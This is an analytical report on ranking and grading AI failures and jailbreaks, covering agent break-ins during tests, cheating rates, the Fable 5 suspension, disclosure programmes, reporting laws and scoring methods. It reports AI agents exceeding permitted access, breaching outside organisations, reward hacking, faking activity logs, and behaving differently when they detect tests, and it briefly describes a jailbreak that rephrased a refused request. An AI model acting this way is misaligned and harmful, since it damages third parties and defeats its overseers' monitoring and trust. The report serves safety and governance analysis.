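An organisation hardly needs a score to see that a failure is urgent once its agents have broken into another company. A triage rule would have been more useful to OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, when a security tool detected unusual scanning inside the research network. Staff traced the scanning to the cybersecurity test, saw that agents were passing messages to one another, and advised that the test didn't need to stop. But pausing a test costs little, because no customer depends on it. If a pause costs $20,000 and would prevent a $10 million breach, it is worthwhile whenever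 the probability of that breach is above 0.2%.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that fits this calculation. On-call staff who receive a severe alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made that estimate in hindsight, so it is weaker evidence than a real alert.

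The incidents also show that an agent's intended permissions can be a poor basis for ranking its failures. OpenAI had designed its test environment to keep agents off the open internet. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave it to them. A ranking based on intended permissions would have put these agents near the bottom.

Runs aren't always independent. One agent in AISI's tests left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI's agents shared passwords and methods. When agents can communicate, one rare success can make the next much more likely, so a failure rate measured on isolated agents will be too low.

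A developer's first explanation can also be wrong. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It later found a fourth case, from January, and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Cutting off internet access would fix an operational mistake, but a reckless model has to be changed because it could fail in the same way elsewhere.

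### Frequent failures and serious ones

Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and averages the rate over 25 scenarios. The table shows the results for four models released in November 2026 and the number of cheating runs to expect per million similar runs.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 11,000 |
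| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80,000 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 186,000 |

Many of these failures may only make the user redo up to an hour of work. If failures were ranked by how often they occur, the break-ins that Anthropic found would come last. They occurred in about 0.004% of the runs Anthropic first reviewed, nearly 200 times less often than GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in Gray Swan's tests.

Frequent minor failures can be a sign of rare serious ones, because both may have the same cause. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face breach to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to get a high score. OpenAI's agents were looking for the answers to their test. A model with the same habit but no access to anything important might only copy an answer from a public web page. A developer should therefore take a high cheating rate more seriously in an agent with powerful permissions.

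Cheating rates vary widely with the task. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated at a rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites the testing organisation METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. A developer therefore needs a rate for the kind of work its customers give the agent.

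The choice of which runs to count matters just as much. Anthropic's first review found one affected run in about 23,500. After the fourth case, the company searched 481 million transcripts, including many from tests that didn't involve hacking. The total of seven affected runs was about one in 69 million. But when Anthropic rebuilt the situation in which Mythos 5 had published malicious software, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. All three rates can be correct, but a developer that uses the 80% figure must multiply it only by the number of runs that meet those unusual conditions.

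Even a large improvement can leave many failures. Suppose retraining cuts the share of runs in which an agent goes beyond its permitted task from 5.51% to 0.07%. In a million runs, the expected number of these failures falls from 55,100 to 700, a reduction of almost 99%. The expected harm may fall by less if the training mostly removed mild failures, and a single irreversible failure among the remaining 700 could do more harm than all the others combined.

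Such a low rate is also hard to measure. Two failures in 3,000 test runs would give a rate of 0.07%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.008% to 0.24%. The developer should expect about 80 to 2,400 failures in a million runs, and may need to plan for the higher number if the harm is severe.

### Does a failure seen only in a test deserve an emergency response?

A developer should treat a failure during a test like one in a released product if the test can affect the outside world. Anthropic's models broke into real organisations while taking a test, and it made no difference to those organisations that it was a test. The usual remedy is to stop the test, which is much easier than withdrawing a product.

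A failure in a properly sealed test is harder to judge, because the released agent may behave better or worse. Testers often remove safeguards that are present in the versions customers use. OpenAI found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it first reported.

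On the other hand, a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. AISI says it can't rule this out for its own tests of whether models sabotage safety research. If an agent recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, its failure rate when it doesn't recognise a test is ten times the measured rate. For example, an agent that fails in 3% of test runs without safeguards might fail in 0.03% with them, or 300 times in a million runs. Correcting for the tests it recognised would raise that to 3,000.

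In a hacking exercise, the effect can go the other way, because a model that thinks its targets are simulated may attack them more readily. In Anthropic's tests of the rebuilt scenario, two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took harmful actions about 30% of the time, always after stating that the environment was simulated. They might stop if they knew the targets were real, but this is uncertain, because Mythos 5 carried on when Anthropic edited the original transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

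With so much uncertainty in both directions, the test rate alone rarely justifies withdrawing a product, but it can justify an urgent investigation. Within a day or two, the developer could repeat the test with the released agent's safeguards and permissions, and search customers' logs for the same behaviour. If the harm would be irreversible, the developer could meanwhile require human approval for the action concerned, such as deleting data or publishing software. This would slow some customers but leave the agent's other work unaffected.

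The log search should cover the agent's actions as well as its written reasoning. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, and they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had written that its environment was simulated, which led the monitors to conclude that no real harm was occurring.

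## Who assigns the grade, and what happens when the parties disagree?

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each investigated incidents involving their own agents and judged the severity themselves. Developers usually grade jailbreaks of their own models too. In June 2026 the US government rejected one of those grades, and Claude Fable 5 went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks.

### The Fable 5 suspension

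Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Within two days, Amazon researchers had got past its cybersecurity filters, and Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. Jassy then raised it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and said other developers' models were also a concern. At least five other companies also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon had mixed interests, since it had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic.

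The next afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that night.

The government's worries went beyond Amazon's report. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. Officials considered Mythos more capable than any other model on the market. Fable is the same model with stronger filters, so a gap in those filters could expose abilities that no other product had.

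Officials had also begun to distrust Anthropic's control over who used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the company had added about 50 organisations to a government-approved list of 111. Officials suspected that one of the additions, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Semafor reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak, but Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that the evidence was unclear. If they were right, fixing the jailbreak was more urgent than its severity alone implied.

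Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, said the company had seen the technique find a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who says the company isn't paying her. In an Atlantic article quoted by Willison (2026), Moussouris explains that Fable refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code", and that some manual steps followed. She considered this normal help for defenders. Over 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls.

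Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to negotiate. On 26 June the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline. Anthropic's new classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls but kept the right to reimpose them. Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models.

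The two sides still disagree about much of what happened.

| Question | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities | It allowed routine defensive work |
| Did other models pose the same risk? | No, because none was as capable as Mythos | Yes, because weaker models produced the same results |
| How much warning did Anthropic get? | Officials spent hours asking it to act | It had 90 minutes and no details of the threat |
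| Did it refuse to fix the problem? | Yes | No, according to a source close to the company |
| Were its first changes good enough? | No | The problem was already solved, and further changes were fine-tuning |

The last row relies on a US official's account of both positions, quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The official said that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Commerce Department's AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both wanted further fixes. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers called both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Both statements can be true, because safeguards can be strong in general and still fail against one known set of prompts.

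### Two baselines and an untested question

Anthropic compared the results in Amazon's report with what weaker models could do, and by that standard attackers gained nothing. Officials compared Fable as a whole with other models, so they saw any gap in its filters as a possible route to abilities that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic's comparison fits the evidence in the report better, but it covers only the vulnerabilities that the report describes.

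The choice of baseline would have decided the jailbreak's grade on CJS, Anthropic's own scale. Scoring stops if a jailbreak gets zero for capability gain. If this one had got even one point, the other axes would have counted too, and a request as ordinary as "fix this code" might score fairly high for discoverability.

Someone could have tested the disputed point directly by running the same prompts on code with flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. The government did run tests, and export-control chief Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). The government hasn't published that evaluation, so outsiders can't check it.

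A quick test could be worth a great deal. Suppose officials thought there was a 5% chance that the prompts would unlock Mythos-level attacks. If they did, there would be a 2% chance of an attack costing $50 billion before the developer had a fix. The expected loss would be

0.05 × 0.02 × $50 billion = $50 million

Suppose a flaw has an estimated 5% chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $50 million, so withdrawing the model at a cost of $30 million would be justified. If a day of testing reduced the estimate to 0.5%, the expected loss would fall to $5 million and withdrawal would no longer be worthwhile. In this invented example, careful people could reach opposite decisions because they disagree about one fact they could test.

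Both sides also had reasons to get the grade wrong. Anthropic had a reason to grade the flaw too low, because a needless shutdown would hurt the company while most of the damage from an attack would fall on others. Officials had a reason to grade it too high, because the public would blame them for an attack but a needless shutdown would do them little harm. The controls ended without an agreement on severity, and Anthropic blocked behaviour it still considered harmless.

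### Developers mark their own work

Most disagreements over severity never reach a government. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies' bounty programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks require researchers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. The company then grades each report against criteria the researcher can't see.

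Anthropic's agreement forbids participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Neither company's terms clearly allow a researcher to warn a second developer whose model has the same flaw. So a researcher who thinks the grade is wrong can't easily ask anyone else to check it.

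Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected developers and publish the finding after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The programme doesn't pay for reports, though. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure after the suspension, since biological risks are at least as serious as cyber risks.

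Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers before release and has many contacts at others, but it still finds that developers contest severity, set their own timelines for fixes and don't guarantee that they will act.

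These accounts come from one side of the dispute, and some of the severity ratings that developers contested may have been too high. But the developer is no better placed to be neutral, and may even have a legal reason to avoid a careful assessment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that a written record of a model's risks could help a plaintiff prove the company was negligent.

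### Why developers want confidentiality and control

Publishing a working jailbreak before there is a fix can help attackers. The case for secrecy is especially strong when the jailbreak gets the model to help with weapons, because the model's answers remain dangerous after the fix. A fixed jailbreak may also work on another company's model or inspire a variation that gets past the new filter. These risks justify keeping the prompts and answers from the public, but they are also a reason to tell other affected developers. Developers can still publish the number of serious reports and how long the fixes took.

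Developers also have practical reasons to do the grading themselves. They can reproduce a finding on the exact version of the model that customers use, search their logs for misuse, and estimate how many legitimate requests a new filter would block. Outsiders would need the company's help with all of this. Keeping some scoring criteria secret may also make it harder to tailor a report to the threshold, though it makes the company's mistakes harder to detect.

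Another reason Google gives for excluding jailbreaks from its disclosure programme is that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks given only a few examples. Google asks users to report bad answers through its products rather than the programme, but the feedback buttons leave no room to describe a technique. A flaw that takes a long time to fix still needs a grade, partly because the developer may have to restrict access in the meantime.

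### Should the government grade jailbreaks?

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a permanent process run by CAISI and the NSA. The two agencies would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and test it on models from across the industry. They would then assess its severity, share the results within the government and decide what to disclose. They would also meet monthly with developers to review whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

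CNAS would have them judge each jailbreak on four axes:

- Universality: does it work for one prompt, many prompts in one domain, or several domains?
- Depth: does it work for a single answer, a longer conversation, or an agent's work on a long task?
- Unlocks: how dangerous are the results, and could people get them elsewhere?
- Diffusion: how many people can obtain or reproduce it?

The assessment would determine the response, which could range from patching the jailbreak to ending public access, with broader changes to the safeguards and identity checks in between. Depth is a useful addition because CJS has no separate axis for whether a jailbreak keeps working during a long agentic task. Testing variants on many models would also have addressed the question that divided Anthropic and the government. CNAS doesn't say how to combine the axes or which result would justify withdrawing a model,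 so officials would still have a lot of discretion.

The agencies have the expertise, and the NSA has classified information about attackers that no developer has. It is less certain that they could act quickly. In June the government took only a day to restrict Fable 5 but more than two weeks to approve its return. Reports may also arrive quickly, since the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours. A government office would probably have to leave routine findings to developers and examine only the serious or disputed ones.

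Government graders would have conflicts of interest too. Before the suspension, the Trump administration had been fighting Anthropic over the terms for military use of its models, and Anthropic was challenging in court its designation as a supply chain risk. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a White House official said the Pentagon dispute was unrelated to the suspension. Published criteria would make that easier to believe. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* criticises private orders to single companies because they leave the industry and the public guessing about the threat. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported in August that the White House was also keeping secret its new framework for evaluating frontier models. Companies that don't know what will trigger an order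 have less reason to share bad news with the government.

### Industry scales and independent graders

A shared industry scale, such as CJS or the Frontier Model Forum's rating system, would be faster to introduce. The companies behind these scales have the necessary expertise, but they share an interest in rarely having to withdraw a product. Amazon invests in Anthropic and sells its models, and it also found the disputed jailbreak and helped write CJS.

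A shared scale wouldn't settle disagreements by itself, because people often give the same software flaw different CVSS labels. It can also favor one party's position. Anthropic gave CJS a moving baseline, so a government that adopted CJS would be accepting the comparison the company argued for in June.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would prefer an independent clearinghouse. It would receive reports all year, grade them with the help of outside specialists, and notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at once. The researcher could publish after a limited period for fixing the flaw. The clearinghouse would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. CERT/CC has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. FLARE-AI, a tool that researchers from several universities released in July 2026, already sends reports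 of AI flaws to CERT/CC.

A clearinghouse would have less reason than a developer to play down a finding, but developers would help write its grading criteria and fund its bounties, and it may hesitate to embarrass its funders. Fixed contributions that developers couldn't withdraw after an unwelcome grade would reduce this problem. The clearinghouse would also need experts cleared to read model answers containing dangerous biological or chemical information, and thieves would want its collection of working jailbreaks.

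Speed is the harder problem. Disclosure periods in software have traditionally lasted a few months, but a developer can block a prompt pattern on a hosted model within hours. Waiting for an outside grade would make users less safe, so the developer should grade the flaw and act first, and the clearinghouse should review the grade afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose something similar for the near term, with developers publishing their criteria and an independent expert hearing appeals. A company could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in published statistics.

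*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes putting independent examiners inside AI companies, as regulators do at large banks and nuclear plants. Within six months, federal agencies would write a common hazard scale modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. Resident examiners could work quickly because they would already have access to the model and its logs, but they might grow too close to the staff they oversee. The scale would grade the hazards of whole models, so examiners would still need a way to rank individual jailbreaks.

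### When the law requires a grade

Reporting laws make developers decide whether an incident is serious enough to count. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this means any of the following:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
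- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

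SB 53 uses a different baseline from CJS. It excludes information that people can get in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", the law's term for a broad, general-purpose AI model. A developer could therefore point to a textbook that contains the same weapon instructions, but not to a rival's chatbot. This keeps each dangerous model from making the next one look harmless. Amazon's jailbreak still wouldn't have required a report, because discovering a jailbreak isn't an incident and nobody had shown that it caused any harm.

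The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) agree to specific deadlines, counted from when they learn their model was involved.

| Rules | Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
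| California | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face showed how much depends on these definitions. Mission Local reports that a state emergency official told California lawmakers the breach "did not meet the threshold" under SB 53. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that nobody was hurt, no catastrophic harm occurred and the agents were taking part in a test.

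However, the exemption for tests applies only to deception, and only in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test measured hacking ability, but METR found that the agents had also faked parts of their activity logs. They arguably deceived their developer outside a test of deception. If so, the remaining question is whether this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU code's category for serious cybersecurity breaches fits the incident more easily, although it isn't clear how the rules would apply to one of the models involved, which was unreleased.

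In both systems the developer usually makes the first judgement, because it knows about the incident before anyone else. Members of the public can also report incidents to California, but they rarely have access to the logs. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. From January 2027 the state must publish an annual summary of reported incidents. The summaries will be anonymised, so outsiders won't be able to check how any particular company graded its incidents.

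## Do the three methods rank the same findings in the same order?

Two people can agree on every fact about a flaw and still disagree about its priority, because they use different methods. In this invented example, a developer has five findings and has to decide which to deal with first:

- A: a public, universal jailbreak. It works on almost any request, but the answers help only novices.
- B: a confidential, narrow jailbreak. It gives expert-level help with one step towards a biological weapon, and only the researcher who reported it knows the technique.
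- C: an uplift trial. The model raised success on a dangerous laboratory task by 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −3 to +33, and the developer has no filter for the subject yet.
- D: a coding agent that runs a million times a day and damages a customer's data about once in a million runs.
- E: two minor flaws. Planted text can make an agent start an extra task, but a permission check stops it. The agent can also launch subagents without permission checks, but outsiders have no known way to trigger this.

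The four-axis sum adds scores on the CJS axes, each assumed to run from 0 to 4. The tree uses the four questions in CISA's directive, reworded for a hosted model, and the directive's deadlines. The third method multiplies the probability of harm in the next two weeks by the loss. An asterisk marks an input the method doesn't properly define for that finding. E has two columns because its flaws could arrive as separate reports or as a pair.

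| | A | B | C | D | E, each flaw | E, as a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0* | 1 | 3 |
| Breadth | 4 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Ease of weaponization | 4 | 1 | 4* | – | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 4 | 0 | 4* | – | 2 | 2 |
| **Sum** | 13 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Can anyone reach the affected version? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has it already happened in real use? | Yes | No | No* | Yes | No | No |
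| Does it work without a person's attention? | Yes | No | No* | Yes* | No | Yes |
| Does it make serious new harm possible? | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Deadline from the tree** | 3 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days | 60 days | 3 days |
| Probability, or expected number of cases | 90% | 0.005% | 0.00058% | 7 cases | 1% | 2% |
| Loss per case | $200,000 | $100 billion | $100 billion | $300,000 | $1 million | $50 million |
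| **Expected loss** | $180,000 | $5 million | $580,000 | $2.1 million | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Rank by sum | 1 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Rank by tree | 1 (tie) | 3 (tie) | 3 (tie) | 1 (tie) | 5 | 1 (tie) |
| Rank by expected loss | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |

For D, 14 million runs produce 14 failures, and a monitor stops half of them. C's figure is two weeks' worth of the $15 million a year calculated earlier for the same trial result.

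With E's flaws scored separately, the sum and the expected loss put seven of the ten possible pairs of the five findings in opposite orders. The tree leaves two pairs tied and orders three of the other eight differently from the expected loss. These findings are deliberately awkward, so the rankings might differ less for a typical queue.

But real software flaws also produce conflicting rankings. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026) applied four scoring systems to a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers shut down in 2015. SSVC's results correlated only weakly with those of the other three. One likely reason is that 621 of the 659 records got the same SSVC outcome, Track, which left little variation to correlate.

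### Why the order changes

A beats B in the sum because its high scores compensate for how little it helps an attacker. It gets 12 of its 13 points from breadth, ease and discoverability. B has the maximum score for capability gain, meaning how much it helps an attacker, but almost no points for anything else.

B's expected loss is 28 times A's. B's potential loss is 500,000 times larger, but B scores only three points higher on capability gain. A is 18,000 times more likely to cause harm and scores eleven points higher on the other axes. A plain sum gives all these points equal weight. If capability gain stands for the loss and the other axes for the probability, one point of capability gain would have to multiply the risk by about 79, and one point on any other axis by about 2.4.

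D comes last in the sum, even though it costs customers about $150,000 a day, because scoring stops at zero for a flaw that gives attackers no new capability.

The tree puts D in joint first place, partly by luck. It has no question about the number of runs, so an agent that ran once a week and had failed once would get the same three days. CERT/CC's guidance lets teams add their own questions. A fifth yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone can undo the damage, would give the tree 32 combinations, which is still manageable.

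E also depends on failed conditions, because each flaw removes the obstacle that keeps the other one minor. Assessing the flaws together changes two of the tree's answers from no to yes and cuts the deadline from 60 days to 3. It also raises the expected loss from $10,000 for each flaw to $1 million for the pair. But none of the methods reveals the connection, so someone has to notice it first.

B ranks first by expected loss because someone assumed a one in 20,000 chance that another person would find the technique and cause a catastrophe within two weeks. The other two methods don't need that estimate, but they ignore most of the difference between a $200,000 loss and a $100 billion one.

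C fits none of the methods well. CJS scores how easily an attacker can obtain and use a technique, but C doesn't involve a technique. The example gives C full marks because anyone can ask the model. An analyst who thought these criteria didn't apply might enter zeros, and C would fall from second place to fourth. The tree requires a yes or no on serious harm, so it can't record that the trial's interval includes zero. Expected loss can use the whole interval, but it depends on the expert guesses behind the $15 million.

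### Which ranks survive a change in the inputs?

The table shows the effect of changing one finding's likelihood at a time by a factor of ten, holding the others fixed. The row for the pair replaces the separate flaws.

| Finding | Ten times less likely | Original estimate | Ten times more likely | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | $500,000 | $5 million | $50 million | 1 to 3 |
| D | $210,000 | $2.1 million | $21 million | 1 to 3 |
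| C | $58,000 | $580,000 | $5.8 million | 1 to 4 |
| A | $18,000 | $180,000 | $200,000 | 4 |
| E, each flaw | $1,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 | 5 |
| E, as a pair | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million | 1 to 5 |

A can rise only to $200,000 because a probability can't exceed 100%. A stays fourth and E's separate flaws stay fifth, but B, C and D can each rank first. The pair can take any rank, so the developer should investigate it before relying on its rank.

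A factor of ten overstates the uncertainty for D, because the developer can count D's failures. If the developer logged 14 failures in two weeks, chance alone would put the true two-week average between about 8 and 23, for an expected loss of $1.1 million to $3.5 million. B's likelihood is much less certain. Suppose there is a 95% chance that its estimate is right to within a factor of ten, and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. If the other estimates are correct, there is an over 99% chance that B outranks A, but only about a 77% chance that it outranks D. The developer can be confident that B outranks A but should treat B and D as close to a tie.

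The decision about how to remedy a finding can stay the same even when the finding's rank changes. Given the earlier figures for each remedy, blocking B's prompt pattern is worthwhile even if B is only a tenth as likely as estimated, which would drop it to third place. Withdrawing the model is worthwhile only if B is more than six times as likely as estimated.

The other two methods respond to a tenfold change only if it alters a score or an answer, and then their results can jump. If another company releases a model that gives novices the same help as A, A's capability gain falls from 1 to 0, so its total falls from 13 to 0 and it drops from first place to a tie for last. If B's technique leaks, its total rises from 5 to 9, but it still ranks behind A and C. Under the tree, B's deadline is 14 days, and it shortens to 3 once someone uses the technique. If the analyst decides that C's trial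 doesn't show serious harm, C's deadline goes from 14 days to 60.

The ranking can also depend on the period over which exploitation is estimated. Hellsten and colleagues converted 30-day EPSS scores into one-year probabilities by assuming that each score stays constant. For 113 flaws with complete data, the median probability rose from 3% to 35%. The conversion keeps flaws in the same order by probability but can change their order by expected loss. For example, one flaw might have a 17% monthly probability of exploitation and a potential cost of $3 million, and another a 99% probability and a potential cost of $1 million. The second flaw has the higher expected loss over a month. Over a year the first does, because its probability rises to about 90% while the second's can hardly rise. For triage, the right period is the time until the next scheduled fix.

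A flaw's rank can change within weeks for administrative reasons. *Ties at the Top* follows CVE-2025-68613, which was in the top 5% by both CVSS (9.9) and EPSS (3.5%) a week after publication. By day 30, the main US database had added its own CVSS score of 8.8. The comparison gives that database's scores precedence, so the flaw dropped out of the top 5% by CVSS. Its EPSS score had meanwhile risen to 63.8%, and CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue in March 2026.

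### Ways of combining the methods

The simplest way to combine the methods is to use a likelihood score as an input to a decision tree. CERT/CC's *Combining EPSS with other Exploitation-Related Decision Points* gives an example that merges EPSS, KEV and reports of exploit code into SSVC's single question about exploitation. An EPSS score above 90% counts as active exploitation even if nobody has reported an attack. A score of 75% to 90% raises the answer by one level, and a score of 55% to 75% does so only if exploit code is public. The 30 possible combinations of inputs produce only three answers, so the main tree needs no extra branches.

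The cut-offs lose information. The EPSS group at FIRST objects that a 50% cut-off treats 49.9% and 50.1% as differently as 0.1% and 99.9%. The cut-offs are also far too high for catastrophic harm. B's 0.005% would not affect the answer, although it is enough to rank B first by expected loss. A developer using this design for jailbreaks would need much lower cut-offs on the branches with the worst consequences.

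Likelihood can also adjust a tree's outcome after the other questions are answered. CERT/CC's *EPSS Quantile Binning as an SSVC Amplifier* moves vulnerabilities in the top quarter of EPSS scores up two levels, those in the next quarter up one, and those in the bottom quarter down one. CERT/CC warns that these example rules are too aggressive because they could raise the priority of half of all vulnerabilities. Applied to AI, the same rules might lower the priority of a finding like B because it is unlikely, even though its original priority was based on its severity.

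CJS combines a score with a gate (the stop at zero capability gain) and an override (reviewers' right to raise a grade). The override could correct two of the sum's worst mistakes, because Anthropic's reasons for raising a grade include a single dangerous output (as with B) and a link with other open findings (as with E). The override couldn't lower A, and it wouldn't help with D because the scale is for jailbreaks.

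Another option is to use likelihood only to order findings within a band. CERT/CC doesn't usually recommend ranking flaws that share an SSVC outcome, but suggests using the EPSS probability if a team wants to rank them. In the invented example, this would put D ahead of A among the findings due in three days, and B ahead of C among those due in 14. Both orderings match the order by expected loss, but only because the losses within each band are similar. If A and D had very different losses, ordering them by likelihood could easily be wrong.

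Some researchers prefer a single formula. Hellsten and colleagues propose two:

*Risk score* = *w*₁ × *CVSS* + *w*₂ × *EPSS* + *w*₃ × *SSVC*

*Priority score* = *CVSS* × (*SSVC* / 10) × (1 + *EPSS*)

The weights *w* add up to 1, and SSVC's four outcomes become the numbers 2, 5, 8 and 10. The two formulas can rank the same flaws differently. In an example from Sophos, a security company, one flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS score of 0.8%, and another has 6.3 and 89.9%. If both have the same SSVC outcome, the first formula with equal weights ranks the flaw with the higher CVSS score first, while the second formula ranks the other flaw first. Rescaling EPSS to run from 0 to 10, like CVSS, would reverse the first formula's order. Hellsten and colleagues call both formulas heuristic and leave their validation to future work.

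Jacobs and colleagues considered multiplying CVSS by EPSS when they proposed EPSS in 2019, but preferred to keep the two numbers separate. A CVSS score is only a rank, so multiplying it by a probability doesn't give an expected loss. The calculation for the five findings avoids this problem by using dollars.

### Do combinations work better in practice?

The evidence is mixed, and one of the most direct tests favours a single method. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) tested a two-stage decision tree on 28,377 flaws published between April 2022 and April 2023. Security companies had reported 90 of these flaws as exploited. A flaw passes the first stage if it is in KEV or has an EPSS score of at least 8.8%, and the second if its CVSS score is at least 7. The approximate number of flaws selected can be calculated from the paper's percentages.

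| Rule | Flaws selected | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 16,000 | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| EPSS of 8.8% or more | 900 | 48.9% | 4.9% |
| In KEV | 105 | 86.7% | 74.3% |
| Two-stage tree | 850 | 85.6% | 9.1% |

Shimizu and Hashimoto emphasise that the tree was 18 times as efficient as CVSS, with slightly lower coverage. But KEV alone did better than the tree on both measures and selected about an eighth as many flaws. Of the exploited flaws found by combining KEV and EPSS, 48 were found by only one of the two methods. Shimizu and Hashimoto mistakenly describe these as flaws that "neither method would capture individually". KEV found 41 of them, so adding EPSS to KEV caught only seven more.

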